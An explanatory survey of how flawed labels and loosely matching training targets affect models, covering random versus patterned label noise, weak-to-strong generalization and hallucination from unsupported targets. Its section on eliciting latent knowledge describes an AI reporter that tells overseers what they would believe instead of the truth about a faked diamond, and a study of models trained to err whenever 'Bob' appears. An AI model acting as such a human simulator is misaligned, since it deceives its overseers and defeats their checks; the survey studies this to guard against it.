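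The comparison isn't clean, because the Hausa set has only about 2,000 training stories and a different noise rate. Networks also don't always copy the rules that labeled their training data. In a later experiment on the English news stories, a model trained on labels from keyword rules reached 86% accuracy, although the rules were right on only 64% of the test stories. On Hausa, the rules scored 48% and the model 46%. Part of the English gain may come from stories that no rule covered, where the model had no mistake to copy.

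*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) made a better-matched comparison. It used 1,827 tweets in which 17 experts had marked each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. Online workers had later labeled the same words, so the researchers could replace expert labels with mistakes that people had actually made. One method inserted individual workers' dissenting labels at random. Another inserted all of one worker's deviations from the experts, then all of the next worker's, until the data reached the desired noise rate. The third inserted wrong labels that most workers had voted for.

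Chong and colleagues trained the same language model on each version, at noise rates from 0% to 20%. When the errors were uniform or depended only on the true class, accuracy against the expert labels stayed high at every rate. With the harder kinds of human error, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the noise rate. The workers' majority labels agreed with the experts on 79.5% of words, and a model trained on them reached only 82.0% accuracy. If the errors had been random and equally frequent, the model would have corrected most of them.

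Majority voting makes this worse in one respect, because the errors that remain, though fewer, are more predictable. It removes slips that only one worker made and keeps the mistakes that most workers share, such as taking "advice" for the verb "advise".

To test whether these borrowed mistakes resemble natural ones, Chong and colleagues measured the gap between a trained model's losses on wrong and right labels. On film reviews, the gap was 5.0 for uniform errors but only 2.7 for real errors that online workers had confirmed. On the tweets, it was 5.6 for uniform errors and 2.3 for majority-vote errors. The researchers found the real errors by checking the reviews with the highest losses, so the gap for all natural errors is probably smaller than 2.7.

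Human errors don't always do this much damage. People mislabeled 40% of the photographs in the worst version of CIFAR-10N, yet a simple classifier still did well. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a wrong answer rarely wins the vote in that dataset. Half as many errors did far more harm on the tweets. It matters less whether a person or a random-number generator made the mistakes than whether the same mistake recurs on inputs that a model can recognize.

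### Tables of records and fine-tuned language models

The same contrast appears in data about people. Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025), in *Fault Lines*, tested 22 kinds of model on 15 tables of records, such as hospital admissions and loan applications. They compared random flips with "biased noise", for which they chose a subgroup in each table, such as people in poverty, and flipped 30% of its labels, mostly in one direction. This changed only about 7% of all labels.

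Random flips barely affected the best models. The accuracy of one gradient-boosting model, which combines many small decision trees, fell from 85.4% with clean labels to 84.3% with 30–40% of them flipped. Biased noise did more damage at much lower rates, reducing a neural network's AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, by 4.4% on average. Random flips did similar damage to the same type of network only when they reached 30–40% of all labels, reducing its AUC from 81.0% to 76.9%. Jackson and colleagues also compared the two at equal overall rates on records about high blood pressure, and accuracy fell more steeply under biased noise.

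The wrong labels don't need to outnumber the correct ones everywhere in a subgroup to have this effect. Suppose a clinic records 30% of its poor patients with high blood pressure as healthy and makes no other mistakes. By the formula for the fraud register, a model will learn a stricter standard for poor patients, flagging them only if the true probability of high blood pressure is above 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, compared with 0.5 for everyone else.

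Overall accuracy can hide such a change. In unemployment data, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy stayed at about 97% under biased noise, but the gap between racial groups in the share of positive cases a model found grew to about 79 percentage points for logistic regression, a simple standard method. Only about 3.5% of the records are positive, so a model that always answered "negative" would be about 96.5% accurate.

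Random errors can affect groups unequally too. When 30% of the labels in a dataset about colleges were flipped at random, the gap in one simple model's error rates between colleges with many veterans and other colleges nearly doubled, from 0.065 to 0.124. Jackson and colleagues attribute such shifts to differences between groups in how common the positive class is.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) extends the comparison to language models that write out their answers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (500 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion), all small by 2026 standards. They corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples with one of three kinds of noise. Label noise reversed a review's sentiment label, substituted the answer to another question, or replaced a translation with an unrelated sentence. The other two kinds added typing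 or grammar mistakes to the input and left the target unchanged. The table gives the scores on clean test data when 40% of the examples were corrupt.

| Task and model | Clean training data | Wrong labels | Typing errors | Grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (accuracy), GPT-2 | 91.3 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Sentiment, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Sentiment, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
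| Question answering (F1, word overlap), GPT-2 | 35.5 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| Question answering, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Question answering, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation (BLEU, phrase overlap), GPT-2 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Translation, Llama-2 | 52.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

Typing and grammar mistakes made little difference in most cases. The target is still right for the input, so these mistakes aren't errors in supervision. A model that trains on them may even learn to handle sloppy text.

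Random wrong labels did considerable harm on sentiment, which qualifies the reassuring results on digits. Sentiment has only one wrong answer, so all the errors on positive reviews give the same wrong label. At a noise rate of 40%, the right label outnumbers the wrong one by only 60 to 40, and by the rule of thumb the model needs 25 times as many examples as with clean labels. Too little data or memorization could explain why Qwen2 fell to 57.7%. In translation, the wrong targets were spread over many unrelated sentences, so none appeared often enough to compete with the right one, and the two larger models lost only about two points.

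Question answering fits this account less well, because its wrong answers were also scattered but did much more damage. Some scores are also erratic. Llama-2's sentiment accuracy was 91.6% with 20% wrong labels, 95.1% with 30% and 85.1% with 40%, so small differences between conditions mean little. All the label errors in the study were random, so it doesn't show how these models respond to patterned ones.

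### When the test set has the same errors

The researchers in these experiments could see the damage because they had correct labels to test against, which developers often lack. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller found in 2021 that the test sets of many popular benchmarks contain wrong labels and that these errors make the results unstable, according to *Working with Label Errors in NLP* (2022), Chong, Hong and Manning's summary of their own study.

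Random errors in a test set make models look worse than they are. Chong and colleagues tested a model on film reviews with 5% of the labels wrong. It scored 90.1% against those labels and 94.2% against the uncorrupted ones. Angluin and Laird's formula for uniform flips predicts almost the same score on the corrupted labels, 89.8%.

Errors that the test set shares with the training data can have the opposite effect. The model trained on the online workers' majority labels scored 89.3% against labels from the same workers, but 82.0% against the experts' labels. A model that agreed with the experts on every word would have scored about 79.5% on the workers' test, about ten points below the model that had learned the workers' mistakes.

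These figures also give a minimum for how many of the workers' mistakes the model copied. The workers mislabeled about 20.5% of words, but the model disagreed with them on only 10.7%. Even if every disagreement fell on a word the workers had mislabeled, the model must have repeated their mistake on at least 9.8% of words, or nearly half of all the mistakes.

The same problem affects choices that developers make before the final test. They usually train several versions of a model and keep the one that does best on a validation set, a separate group of held-out examples. On the film reviews, Chong and colleagues found that using a validation set with 5% wrong labels led to choosing the tenth-best version, which had a true accuracy of 94.2%. Using correct labels led to choosing one with 95.8%.

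Patterned errors can also make the validation set an unreliable guide to when to stop training. Zhu's method of stopping BERT when its validation score peaked worked with noisy validation labels as long as the errors were random. When the same rules had labeled both the training and the validation stories, the validation score could keep rising while the model learned the rules' mistakes. Zhu found that choosing a good stopping point then required at least a few correct labels.

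## Does a capable model copy its supervisor's mistakes?

A network trained from scratch can learn a task only from its labels, but a pretrained language model has processed so much text that it may distinguish sarcastic reviews from sincere ones before it is trained on any ratings. Flawed labels might then only indicate which of the model's existing abilities the developers want it to use. But the same text contains plenty of evidence about how people misjudge things, so the model may be just as able to predict the raters' mistakes.

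### Telling the truth or predicting the supervisor

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) uses computer code to explain why a capable model might not copy its supervisor's mistakes. A model that can write complicated programs should also be able to tell whether a program does what the user asked. A supervisor who can't follow the code therefore only has to bring out this ability with labels, not teach it.

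In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why this might fail. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people judge whether the predicted video looks good. Some sequences might replace the diamond with a convincing fake. To predict the video correctly, the system has to represent the swap somewhere, even though the camera doesn't show it. The developers therefore train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People who have seen the videos and the actions provide the answers it is trained on.

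This training could produce two very different reporters. A direct translator converts what the system represents into human terms, while a human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answers wherever people can tell what happened. But if a convincing fake has replaced the diamond, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is still there. If people made any mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator reproduces them and so gets a lower loss than the direct translator.

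The cross-entropy formula gives the size of this advantage. Suppose 1% of the answers to yes-or-no questions are mistakes that the human simulator predicts perfectly. A direct translator that is equally confident on every question does best by giving its answers a probability of 0.99. Its average loss is −0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01, or about 0.056. The human simulator's loss can approach zero, and training on more answers from the same people doesn't close the gap.

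Christiano and colleagues nevertheless don't consider mistakes the main obstacle. Even with perfect answers, the two reporters would have the same loss, so the data would not favor the direct translator. If some method did favor it, a small number of mistakes would not change that. For example, if 10,000 answers were enough to train the direct translator, any error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable. With a billion answers, the rate might have to be about one in a billion, which they think people could achieve by answering only when they are confident. They cite Yudkowsky as someone who considers the mistakes more important.

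This is deliberately a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they find one plausible case where it would fail, so their examples show what could happen but not how often it does.

### Small models as supervisors

To measure this, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used small language models in place of human supervisors. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. They also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels to see how well it could do. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

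Burns and colleagues scored each student by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the larger model's performance after training on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that exactly copies its supervisor recovers nothing. Later studies, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), use the same procedure and measure.

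Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, including sentiment and commonsense reasoning, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing with the smallest supervisors but sometimes over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Students did worst as reward models for ChatGPT, which had to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. There they usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Reward modeling is the task closest to how developers train chatbots, and Burns and colleagues couldn't explain why it was so much harder.

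The students did copy mistakes. A student that answered every question correctly would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right, but the actual agreement was often noticeably higher. In a hypothetical yes-or-no task, suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of questions, the student is right on 80%, and they agree on 80%. Then both are right on 65% and both are wrong on 15%, so the student has copied half of the supervisor's mistakes but is still more accurate by ten percentage points.

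Copying also increased during training. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy, measured against correct labels, often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. The students were learning regularities in the supervisor's mistakes. They can't have been memorizing examples, which is what hurt BERT, because no example had come up twice. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the recovered share by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

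One result goes against the worry about human simulators. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller models, at least with limited data. They warn that this may not carry over to human supervisors. Pretraining on human text teaches a model what people say and believe, but models aren't pretrained to predict a smaller model's errors. The results may therefore understate how much of a problem imitation will be.

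They also worried that pretraining had made the tasks too easy, because internet text contains many similar questions with human answers. To check, they had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, supervise newer image models pretrained without labels. The newer models still recovered about half of the gap.

### Mistakes that are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues then varied the mistakes. In one experiment on science questions, every model was a linear classifier that used features from the same language model. The supervisors used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly. It barely improved on its supervisors and copied many of their mistakes. When the researchers replaced the supervisors' labels with labels that were equally accurate but had random errors, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

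They also combined the two by adding random errors to the labels of one imperfect supervisor. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the random errors were added. It had learned the supervisor's own errors but not the random ones.

In another comparison, the researchers started from correct labels and flipped as many as a weak model would get wrong. They flipped labels at random, on the longest or shortest questions, or on the questions where a well-trained large model was least or most sure of the right answer. Results varied widely even though the labels were equally accurate. Students learned the errors on the longest questions much faster than they learned a weak model's natural errors, presumably because length is an easy cue. With random flips, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

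In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to every question that gave the weak model's opinion and asked the student what it thought. Students could then match their labels perfectly by repeating that opinion. On average they recovered 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. Adding a loss term that rewards a student for confidence in its own predictions raised recovery to about 80% on the original tasks, but only to about 5% here.

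Human supervisors don't write their opinion into every question, so this result is an extreme case and doesn't predict what would happen under ordinary supervision. But the large model had the same abilities in both versions of the task, and being able to find the right answer didn't help once an easier rule fit the training labels better.

### How disagreement can measure improvement

Some theorists have tried to calculate a student's improvement from how much it disagrees with its supervisor, usually called the teacher in this work. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves the first such result, for numerical predictions scored by their average squared error. The average squared difference between the student's and the teacher's predictions is called the misfit. In the general form that Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman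 Bias-Variance Decomposition*, give,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + remainder.

For example, suppose a teacher estimates house prices in units of $10,000. It overprices every house by 1, then adds 2 if the house number is odd and subtracts 2 if it is even. Its errors are +3 on odd-numbered houses and −1 on even-numbered ones, so its average squared error is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. A student then learns from these estimates without seeing the house numbers. Its best fit averages over odd and even, so it overprices every house by 1 and has a squared error of 1. It differs from the teacher by 2 on every house, so the misfit is 4. The bound is 5 − 4 = 1, which equals the student's error.

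The reason is geometric. The truth, the teacher and the student can be treated as three points. The teacher's and student's errors are their squared distances from the truth, and the misfit is the squared distance between teacher and student. Training moves the student to the point nearest the teacher among those it can reach. If it can also reach the truth, and the reachable points form a convex set (one that contains every point between any two of its members), then the angle at the student is at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the teacher's error is therefore at least the student's error plus the misfit.

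If the student had access to the house numbers, it would copy the teacher exactly. The misfit would be zero and the error would be 5. The bound would still be correct, but it would not guarantee any improvement. In this example, the student improves on the teacher only because it cannot represent part of the teacher's mistake, and a more capable student would do worse.

The remainder is zero only under the assumptions in the geometric argument. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* adds one term for when the student can only approximate the truth, and others for when training examples are limited. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the bound to cross-entropy, and so to classification. This extension also requires the set of possible students to be convex, which sets of classifiers usually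 aren't. Averaging the predictions of several students avoids this requirement, but adds an error term that shrinks as the number of students grows.

Xu and colleagues don't assume convexity or that the student can reach the truth. They treat the teacher as one of many that the same training process could have produced, and ask which of these might have produced the student. For squared error, their remainder is twice the product of the student's typical distance from the truth and its typical distance from the average of those teachers. The remainder is zero if the student matches that average.

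Suppose half of the possible teachers overprice a house by 3 and the other half by 1. Their average squared error is 5. A student that gives the average of their prices is 2 too high, so its squared error is 4, and the misfit is 1. The student's price removes the variation between teachers but keeps their average error of 2. The bound therefore has the same limit as adding experts to a panel, which can't average out a misjudgment they all share.

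Limited training can have a similar effect to limited ability. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study a very wide student network that can represent all of its teacher's mistakes. If training runs indefinitely, the student reproduces the teacher. But it learns simple patterns first, so if the task is simple and the teacher's mistakes are complicated, stopping at the right time prevents it from learning most of the mistakes. It would still learn a mistake that was as simple as the task itself. With the right stopping time, the student's error can shrink to roughly the square of the teacher's, on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1. A teacher with an error of 0.01 could produce a student with an error of around 0.0001, give or take a constant factor. No stopping time can do better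 than the square in their model, and the student does worse on some tasks with both simple and complicated parts because each part has a different best stopping time.

### Which mistakes a student inherits

If students filter out some mistakes and keep others, the most accurate supervisor isn't necessarily the best one. Li and Cai (2026) work this out in *Accuracy Is Not Value* for students that learn linearly, such as a simple predictor on top of a frozen network. In their main case, the student's error consists of the error it would make even with correct labels and the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent.

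In the house-price example, this can make the more accurate supervisor produce the less accurate student. Suppose a second supervisor overprices every house by 1.5 but ignores house numbers. Its squared error is 2.25, compared with 5 for the first supervisor. A student without house numbers learns all of the second supervisor's error, so its own squared error is also 2.25, compared with 1 if it learns from the first supervisor.

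In Li and Cai's example, supervisors have an average error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This could happen if the supervisor's error consists of two parts, 1 and 4, and the student inherits only one of them, in addition to an error of 2 that it would make anyway. Its total error is then 3 if it inherits the smaller part and 6 if it inherits the larger.

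Earlier work on language models supports the same conclusion. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student that is right 60% of the time can learn from a supervisor that is right 70% of the time and reach 75%. It attributes the gain to the two models' complementary knowledge. The study tested 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks and measured how similar the student and supervisor were before training. Li and Cai cite it as evidence that a student's gain depends on this complementarity as well as on the supervisor's accuracy.

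A developer can't measure which mistakes a student will inherit from its supervisor without some correct labels. Li and Cai construct two possible truths that fit the same inputs and the same supervisor and student predictions. The student's squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's under one truth and 3 lower under the other. The misfit, which is the difference between the student's and supervisor's predictions, is the same in both cases. It doesn't guarantee a gain here because the original bound assumes the student can fully represent the truth, and this student can't fully represent either one.

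No one yet knows how often a supervisor's accuracy is a misleading guide to the quality of its students in practice. In a simulation, Li and Cai ranked supervisors by accuracy and by the quality of the students they produced. The correlation between the rankings was 0.70 when the supervisors' errors were spread evenly in all directions, but only 0.34 when the errors had more structure. Li and Cai built these supervisors themselves, and all their experiments use synthetic data. Their results don't cover ordinary fine-tuning of a whole language model, except where it behaves approximately linearly.

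### When the student's examples differ from the teacher's

Even with the same teacher and student, changing which examples the teacher labels can change how many of the teacher's mistakes the student copies. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies tasks with a misleading cue. For example, most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a model may rely on the background. Animals in unusual places form the minority group. Liu and colleagues vary this group's share separately in the teacher's training data and in the photographs the teacher labels for the student.

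Their theory covers numerical predictions by linear models. Both models can represent the truth, and the teacher makes mistakes only because its training data are limited and noisy. Let *a* be the minority share in the teacher's data, *b* the share in the student's data and *t* the share in the test. If the teacher and the student represent backgrounds in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of examples, their errors are proportional to

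teacher: *k* + (*t* − *a*)²*s*,

student: 1 + (*b* − *a*)²*s*,

where *s* measures how distinct the groups are and *k* is one more than the number of background features the teacher uses. The table gives the errors on a balanced test (*t* = 0.5) for *k* = 2 and *s* = 20.

| Minority share in teacher's data | Minority share in student's data | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
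| 40% | 10% | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 10% | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 50% | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 10% | 2.0 | 4.2 |

The student always does better than the teacher if the shares match, but it can do worse if they differ. The squared difference arises for the same reason as in fitting a line to scattered points, where the line is most reliable at the average of the points and its expected squared error grows with the squared distance from that average. A student that ignores the teacher's background features in effect learns the teacher's answers at the average background of its own examples. If that average is far from the teacher's training data, the answers are less reliable, and giving the student more examples doesn't correct them.

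Developers who give a student balanced examples because its teacher learned from unbalanced data may therefore increase the student's error. In the table, balanced examples raise it from 1.0 to 4.2.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs. They used four datasets with misleading cues, including one in which the background usually matches the kind of bird. They paired five pretrained image models as teachers and students, training only the last layer of each. When the teacher had learned from balanced data, students improved as the minority share in their own data rose toward one half. When the teacher had learned from the original data, in which the minority share was 5% or less, students trained on examples with the same low share beat it on average in all four datasets. This gain shrank as the students' examples became more balanced. Since the teacher stayed the same within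 each comparison, the students themselves had become less accurate.

The teacher in these experiments is more reliable on some groups than on others. The experiments don't include a teacher with a fixed wrong belief, like the raters who take sarcasm literally. Matching the student's examples to such a teacher's would only reproduce the cases the teacher gets wrong.

### Right answers behind wrong ones

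A model that gives its supervisor's wrong answer may still represent the right one internally. Researchers can look for it with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations, which are the numbers that represent its state at one point in a text. Burns and colleagues trained such probes with correct labels on several language tasks. The probes were right 72% of the time on the original large model and 78% after the model was fine-tuned on a weak supervisor's flawed labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Fine-tuning on the flawed labels had made the right answers easier to read from the activations, even though the model's own answers were less accurate than the probe's.

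In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created a sharper version of this situation by fine-tuning language models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise. Because the training data specify which output the model should give, they don't test whether a model would learn truth or imitation on its own, but they do allow that test for a probe. As *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) explains, the researchers could train a probe only on prompts without "Bob". On those prompts, the model's output is the right answer, so the probe could learn to track either one, much like the reporter in the vault.

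The probes mostly tracked the right answer, especially when they used activations from the middle layers. With "Bob" in the prompt, the best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between truthful and untruthful contexts. On questions harder than those in the probe's training data, it recovered 75%.

This is encouraging evidence about the case that Christiano and colleagues consider fundamental, in which both rules fit the training answers equally well. It doesn't address the advantage that mistakes give the human simulator, because the labels for the probes were correct. Also, a single word determined whether the fine-tuned models gave right or wrong answers, whereas a human supervisor's mistakes depend on what the supervisor can see and understand.

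## Why can a loosely matching target teach a model to invent?

A supervisor can also mislead a model by knowing more than the input shows. People who write texts for a model to imitate often add details from memory or from other documents. *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (Kang and Hashimoto, 2020) gives the example of a news article that opens with Microsoft unveiling a new operating system. Its headline adds that businesses can get the software on Thursday. The day may well be right, but a model that sees only the opening sentence can't work it out. If the model learns from many such headlines, it will start to invent days.

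The headline is a loose target, a training text that matches its input only roughly because the writer added, dropped or changed something. "Thursday" is unsupported content, meaning the input doesn't justify it, whether or not it is true. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, likewise separate faithfulness to the source from factual accuracy. They identify mismatches between inputs and targets as the main way training data lead models to make things up.

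### What the input determines

Suppose a model learns to write short biographies from a table that gives a person's name and job. The designers want it to use only the table, but 60% of the biographies in its training data also mention the person's birthplace. Ten cities appear equally often as birthplaces, and nothing in the table indicates which one is right. *Controlled Hallucinations* (Filippova, 2020) reports a similar figure for WikiBio, a large collection of Wikipedia tables and biographies, where 62% of the biographies contain information that isn't in the table.

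Each biography in the example has two parts. The table determines D, the name and the job. It doesn't determine U, which is either a birthplace or nothing. Because a language model predicts a text piece by piece, its loss on the whole biography is the sum of its losses on the two parts:

loss = −log *p*(D | table) − log *p*(U | table, D).

Ignoring differences in wording, the model can bring the D term close to zero by learning to copy the table. It can't do the same for U, because tables with no clue to the birthplace are paired with different endings. As with labels, the best it can do is match the frequencies of those endings, giving 40% probability to no birthplace and 6% to each city. The average loss on U is then about 2.05, using natural logarithms.

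Leaving the birthplace out would result in a higher loss. A model that did so with probability 99%, and divided the remaining 1% among the cities, would have an average loss of 4.15. Kang and Hashimoto point out that a single target with zero probability makes the loss infinite, so a model that ruled out birthplaces altogether would have infinite loss. Training therefore pushes the model toward naming some city rather than leaving the birthplace out.

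The same thing would happen even if every birthplace in the biographies were correct. The model would still learn only how common each city is, which doesn't tell it where a new person was born. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves something similar for pretraining: when facts follow no pattern, a model that fits its training text well will still produce false statements, even if that text contains no errors.

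However, 60% of the targets are wrong when judged against the intended behavior, and the error is partly systematic. The model can learn that a birthplace usually follows the job, but not which birthplace to name. It therefore learns to name a city without the knowledge that let the writers name the right one.

In *PAST*, Feng, Feng and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this for a student that imitates a better-informed teacher, such as a copy of itself that has seen the solution to a math problem. The average gap between them is the sum of two terms. One measures how much the teacher's next word depends on the extra information, and a student without that information can't reduce it. Training can shrink only the other, which is the student's distance from the teacher's average behavior over everything the teacher might know. Feng and colleagues construct a task in which the teacher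 always succeeds but its average behavior already matches the student's, so the student learns nothing. In a ten-step version, the student succeeds once in 512 attempts.

### Why averaging doesn't remove invented details

How often the biographies contain a wrong city depends on how the model picks its text. The table assumes that new people also come from the ten cities in equal numbers.

| Method of picking the text | Biographies that name a city | Biographies that name a wrong city |
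|---|---|---|
| Sample each step according to its probability | 60% | 54% |
| Always take the likeliest next step | 100% | 90% |
| Find the likeliest complete text | 0% | 0% |

A model that samples names a city 60% of the time and is right in a tenth of those cases. A model that always takes the most likely next step invents more often. It names a city every time, because continuing with a birthplace is more likely (60%) than stopping (40%), but it still has to choose among ten equally likely cities.

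Scattered errors in the product review labels didn't change the classifier's most likely answer, because the labels on similar reviews answered the same question and most of them were right. The biographies give the birthplaces of different people, so averaging them yields the mix of cities in the population, and adding more biographies only makes the estimate of that mix more precise. The only question they all answer is whether to mention a birthplace, and most of them do mention one, which is the opposite of what the designers want.

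Averaging makes generated text more accurate when the writers answer the same question and make different mistakes. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 experts who wrote about a fictional world. Each expert knew 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest. A small language model trained on their texts completed more than 80% of the facts correctly when it always chose the most likely next word, but its accuracy stayed near 20% when it sampled.

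According to *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), if every expert is equally likely to answer each question, a model that samples from what it has learned performs only as well as the experts do on average, so it can't beat the best of them. A model that chooses its most likely answer can beat the best expert, because this amounts to taking a majority vote. The paper's chess model learned from players rated no higher than 1,000 and reached about 1,500 when it almost always chose its most likely move.

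A classifier can lose the protection too, if training continues until it fits every label. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained an image network to tell animals from objects after labeling 30% of the cats as objects. Once the network fit all its training labels, it classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects. Its answers were distributed much like samples from the training labels, instead of always matching the more common label for cats, "animal."

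Text is also more likely than a classifier's answer to contain an error, because it involves many such choices. If a biography included five independent details like the birthplace, a model that sampled them would get at least one wrong in 98% of its outputs.

Searching for the most likely complete text avoids the wrong cities in the example, because leaving out the birthplace has a probability of 40% and each city only 6%. But this search can't tell an invented detail from a supported one that can be worded in many ways. If the table did list the birthplace and writers mentioned it in ten equally common ways, the probabilities would be the same as in the example, and the search would leave out a supported fact. Similarly, in machine translation, there is strong evidence that a model's most likely output is often an empty text, even though sampling rarely produces one, according to *Is MAP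 Decoding All You Need?* (2020). Yoshida and Goyal (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that even a perfect model can have this defect, because a tiny amount of repetitive junk in the training data can be more likely than any one good text.

### A demonstrator who knows more than the learner

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give a formal account of what happens when a model imitates someone with hidden information. Let *θ* be what the demonstrator knows and the learner can't see. The demonstrator takes action *a* with probability P(*a* | *θ*). The learner sees only the actions, so it learns their average over everything the demonstrator might know:

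P(*a*) = Σ P(*a* | *θ*) P(*θ*), summed over all values of *θ*.

In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The demonstrator knows where the prize is. In the recorded data, the demonstrator opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. A learner that imitates this picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, when the correct probability is one half.

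The learner is too certain because it treats its own choice as though the demonstrator had made it. In the data, the demonstrator opened box 1 only when the prize was there, so P(*θ* = 1 | *a* = 1) = 1. The learner's own choice is random and gives no evidence of where the prize is, so Ortega and colleagues treat it as an intervention, written do(*a*), which leaves the learner's beliefs about the hidden information unchanged: P(*θ* | do(*a*)) = P(*θ*). With this correction, the learner still opens a box at random but is no longer sure that the prize is inside.

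In the biographies, *θ* includes the birthplace. Once the model has written "born in Lisbon", it continues as a writer who knew the birthplace would. If the training biographies go on to mention nationalities and local schools, the model may call the person Portuguese and add a school in Lisbon. The false details are then consistent with one another, which makes them harder for a reader to notice. A post on the Alignment Forum, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, describes this kind of imitation as guessing the missing facts and then acting as confidently as if one had observed them. It warns that the failure is hard to detect because nothing in the output shows that information was missing.

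Ortega and colleagues illustrate the effect over many steps with five slot machines. One pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%, and a demonstrator who knows the best machine plays it 60% of the time. An imitator that treats its own past choices as evidence settles on a wrong machine in two of the three runs they show. When the imitator instead treats its choices as interventions, it ends up mostly playing the best machine in all three runs.

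Ortega and colleagues point out that the problem would remain even if the dataset contained every possible sequence of actions and results, because the recordings don't reveal what the demonstrator knew. They solve it by letting the learner act during training and asking the demonstrator at each step what the right action would have been. Developers who have only recordings must make assumptions about the hidden information. The problem has little effect on language models, however, if the text so far reveals most of that information.

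### Rewording, omission and addition

A loose target may have the same content as its input in different words. Some writers use "is a chemist" and others "works as a chemist", and a model that learns both will harmlessly vary its wording. The loss treats this variation the same way as the variation in birthplaces. According to Kang and Hashimoto, a model should learn some variations and not others, but the usual loss makes it reproduce them all.

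When the training biographies leave out details from the table, the model learns to leave them out too. If 30% of the biographies omit the job, a model that samples will omit it about 30% of the time, while a model that picks the most likely next step will always include it. If more than half omit the job, the second model will never mention it. Writers can also replace "chemist" with "scientist", which teaches the model to be less specific than the table. The resulting biographies are less useful but contain nothing false.

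Targets that add details missing from the table, such as birthplaces, teach a model to invent. Substitutions, such as "physicist" for "chemist", can teach it too, but as with wrong labels, the right word remains the most likely unless writers regularly make the same substitution. When a target adds a birthplace, the table contains no correct one the model could give instead, so the only alternative is to leave the birthplace out.

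### When a model will invent

Details added to the target do little harm if the model can recover them from the input. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) takes this criterion from robotics, where a driving program that saw only camera images successfully imitated one that knew the exact layout of the scene, because the images contained the information it needed. A partial clue helps in proportion to how much it reveals. If the table also lists a school, and 80% of people were born in the city where they went to school, a model that takes the most likely next step names a wrong city in 20% of biographies instead of 90%, and one that samples does so in about 21% instead of 54%.

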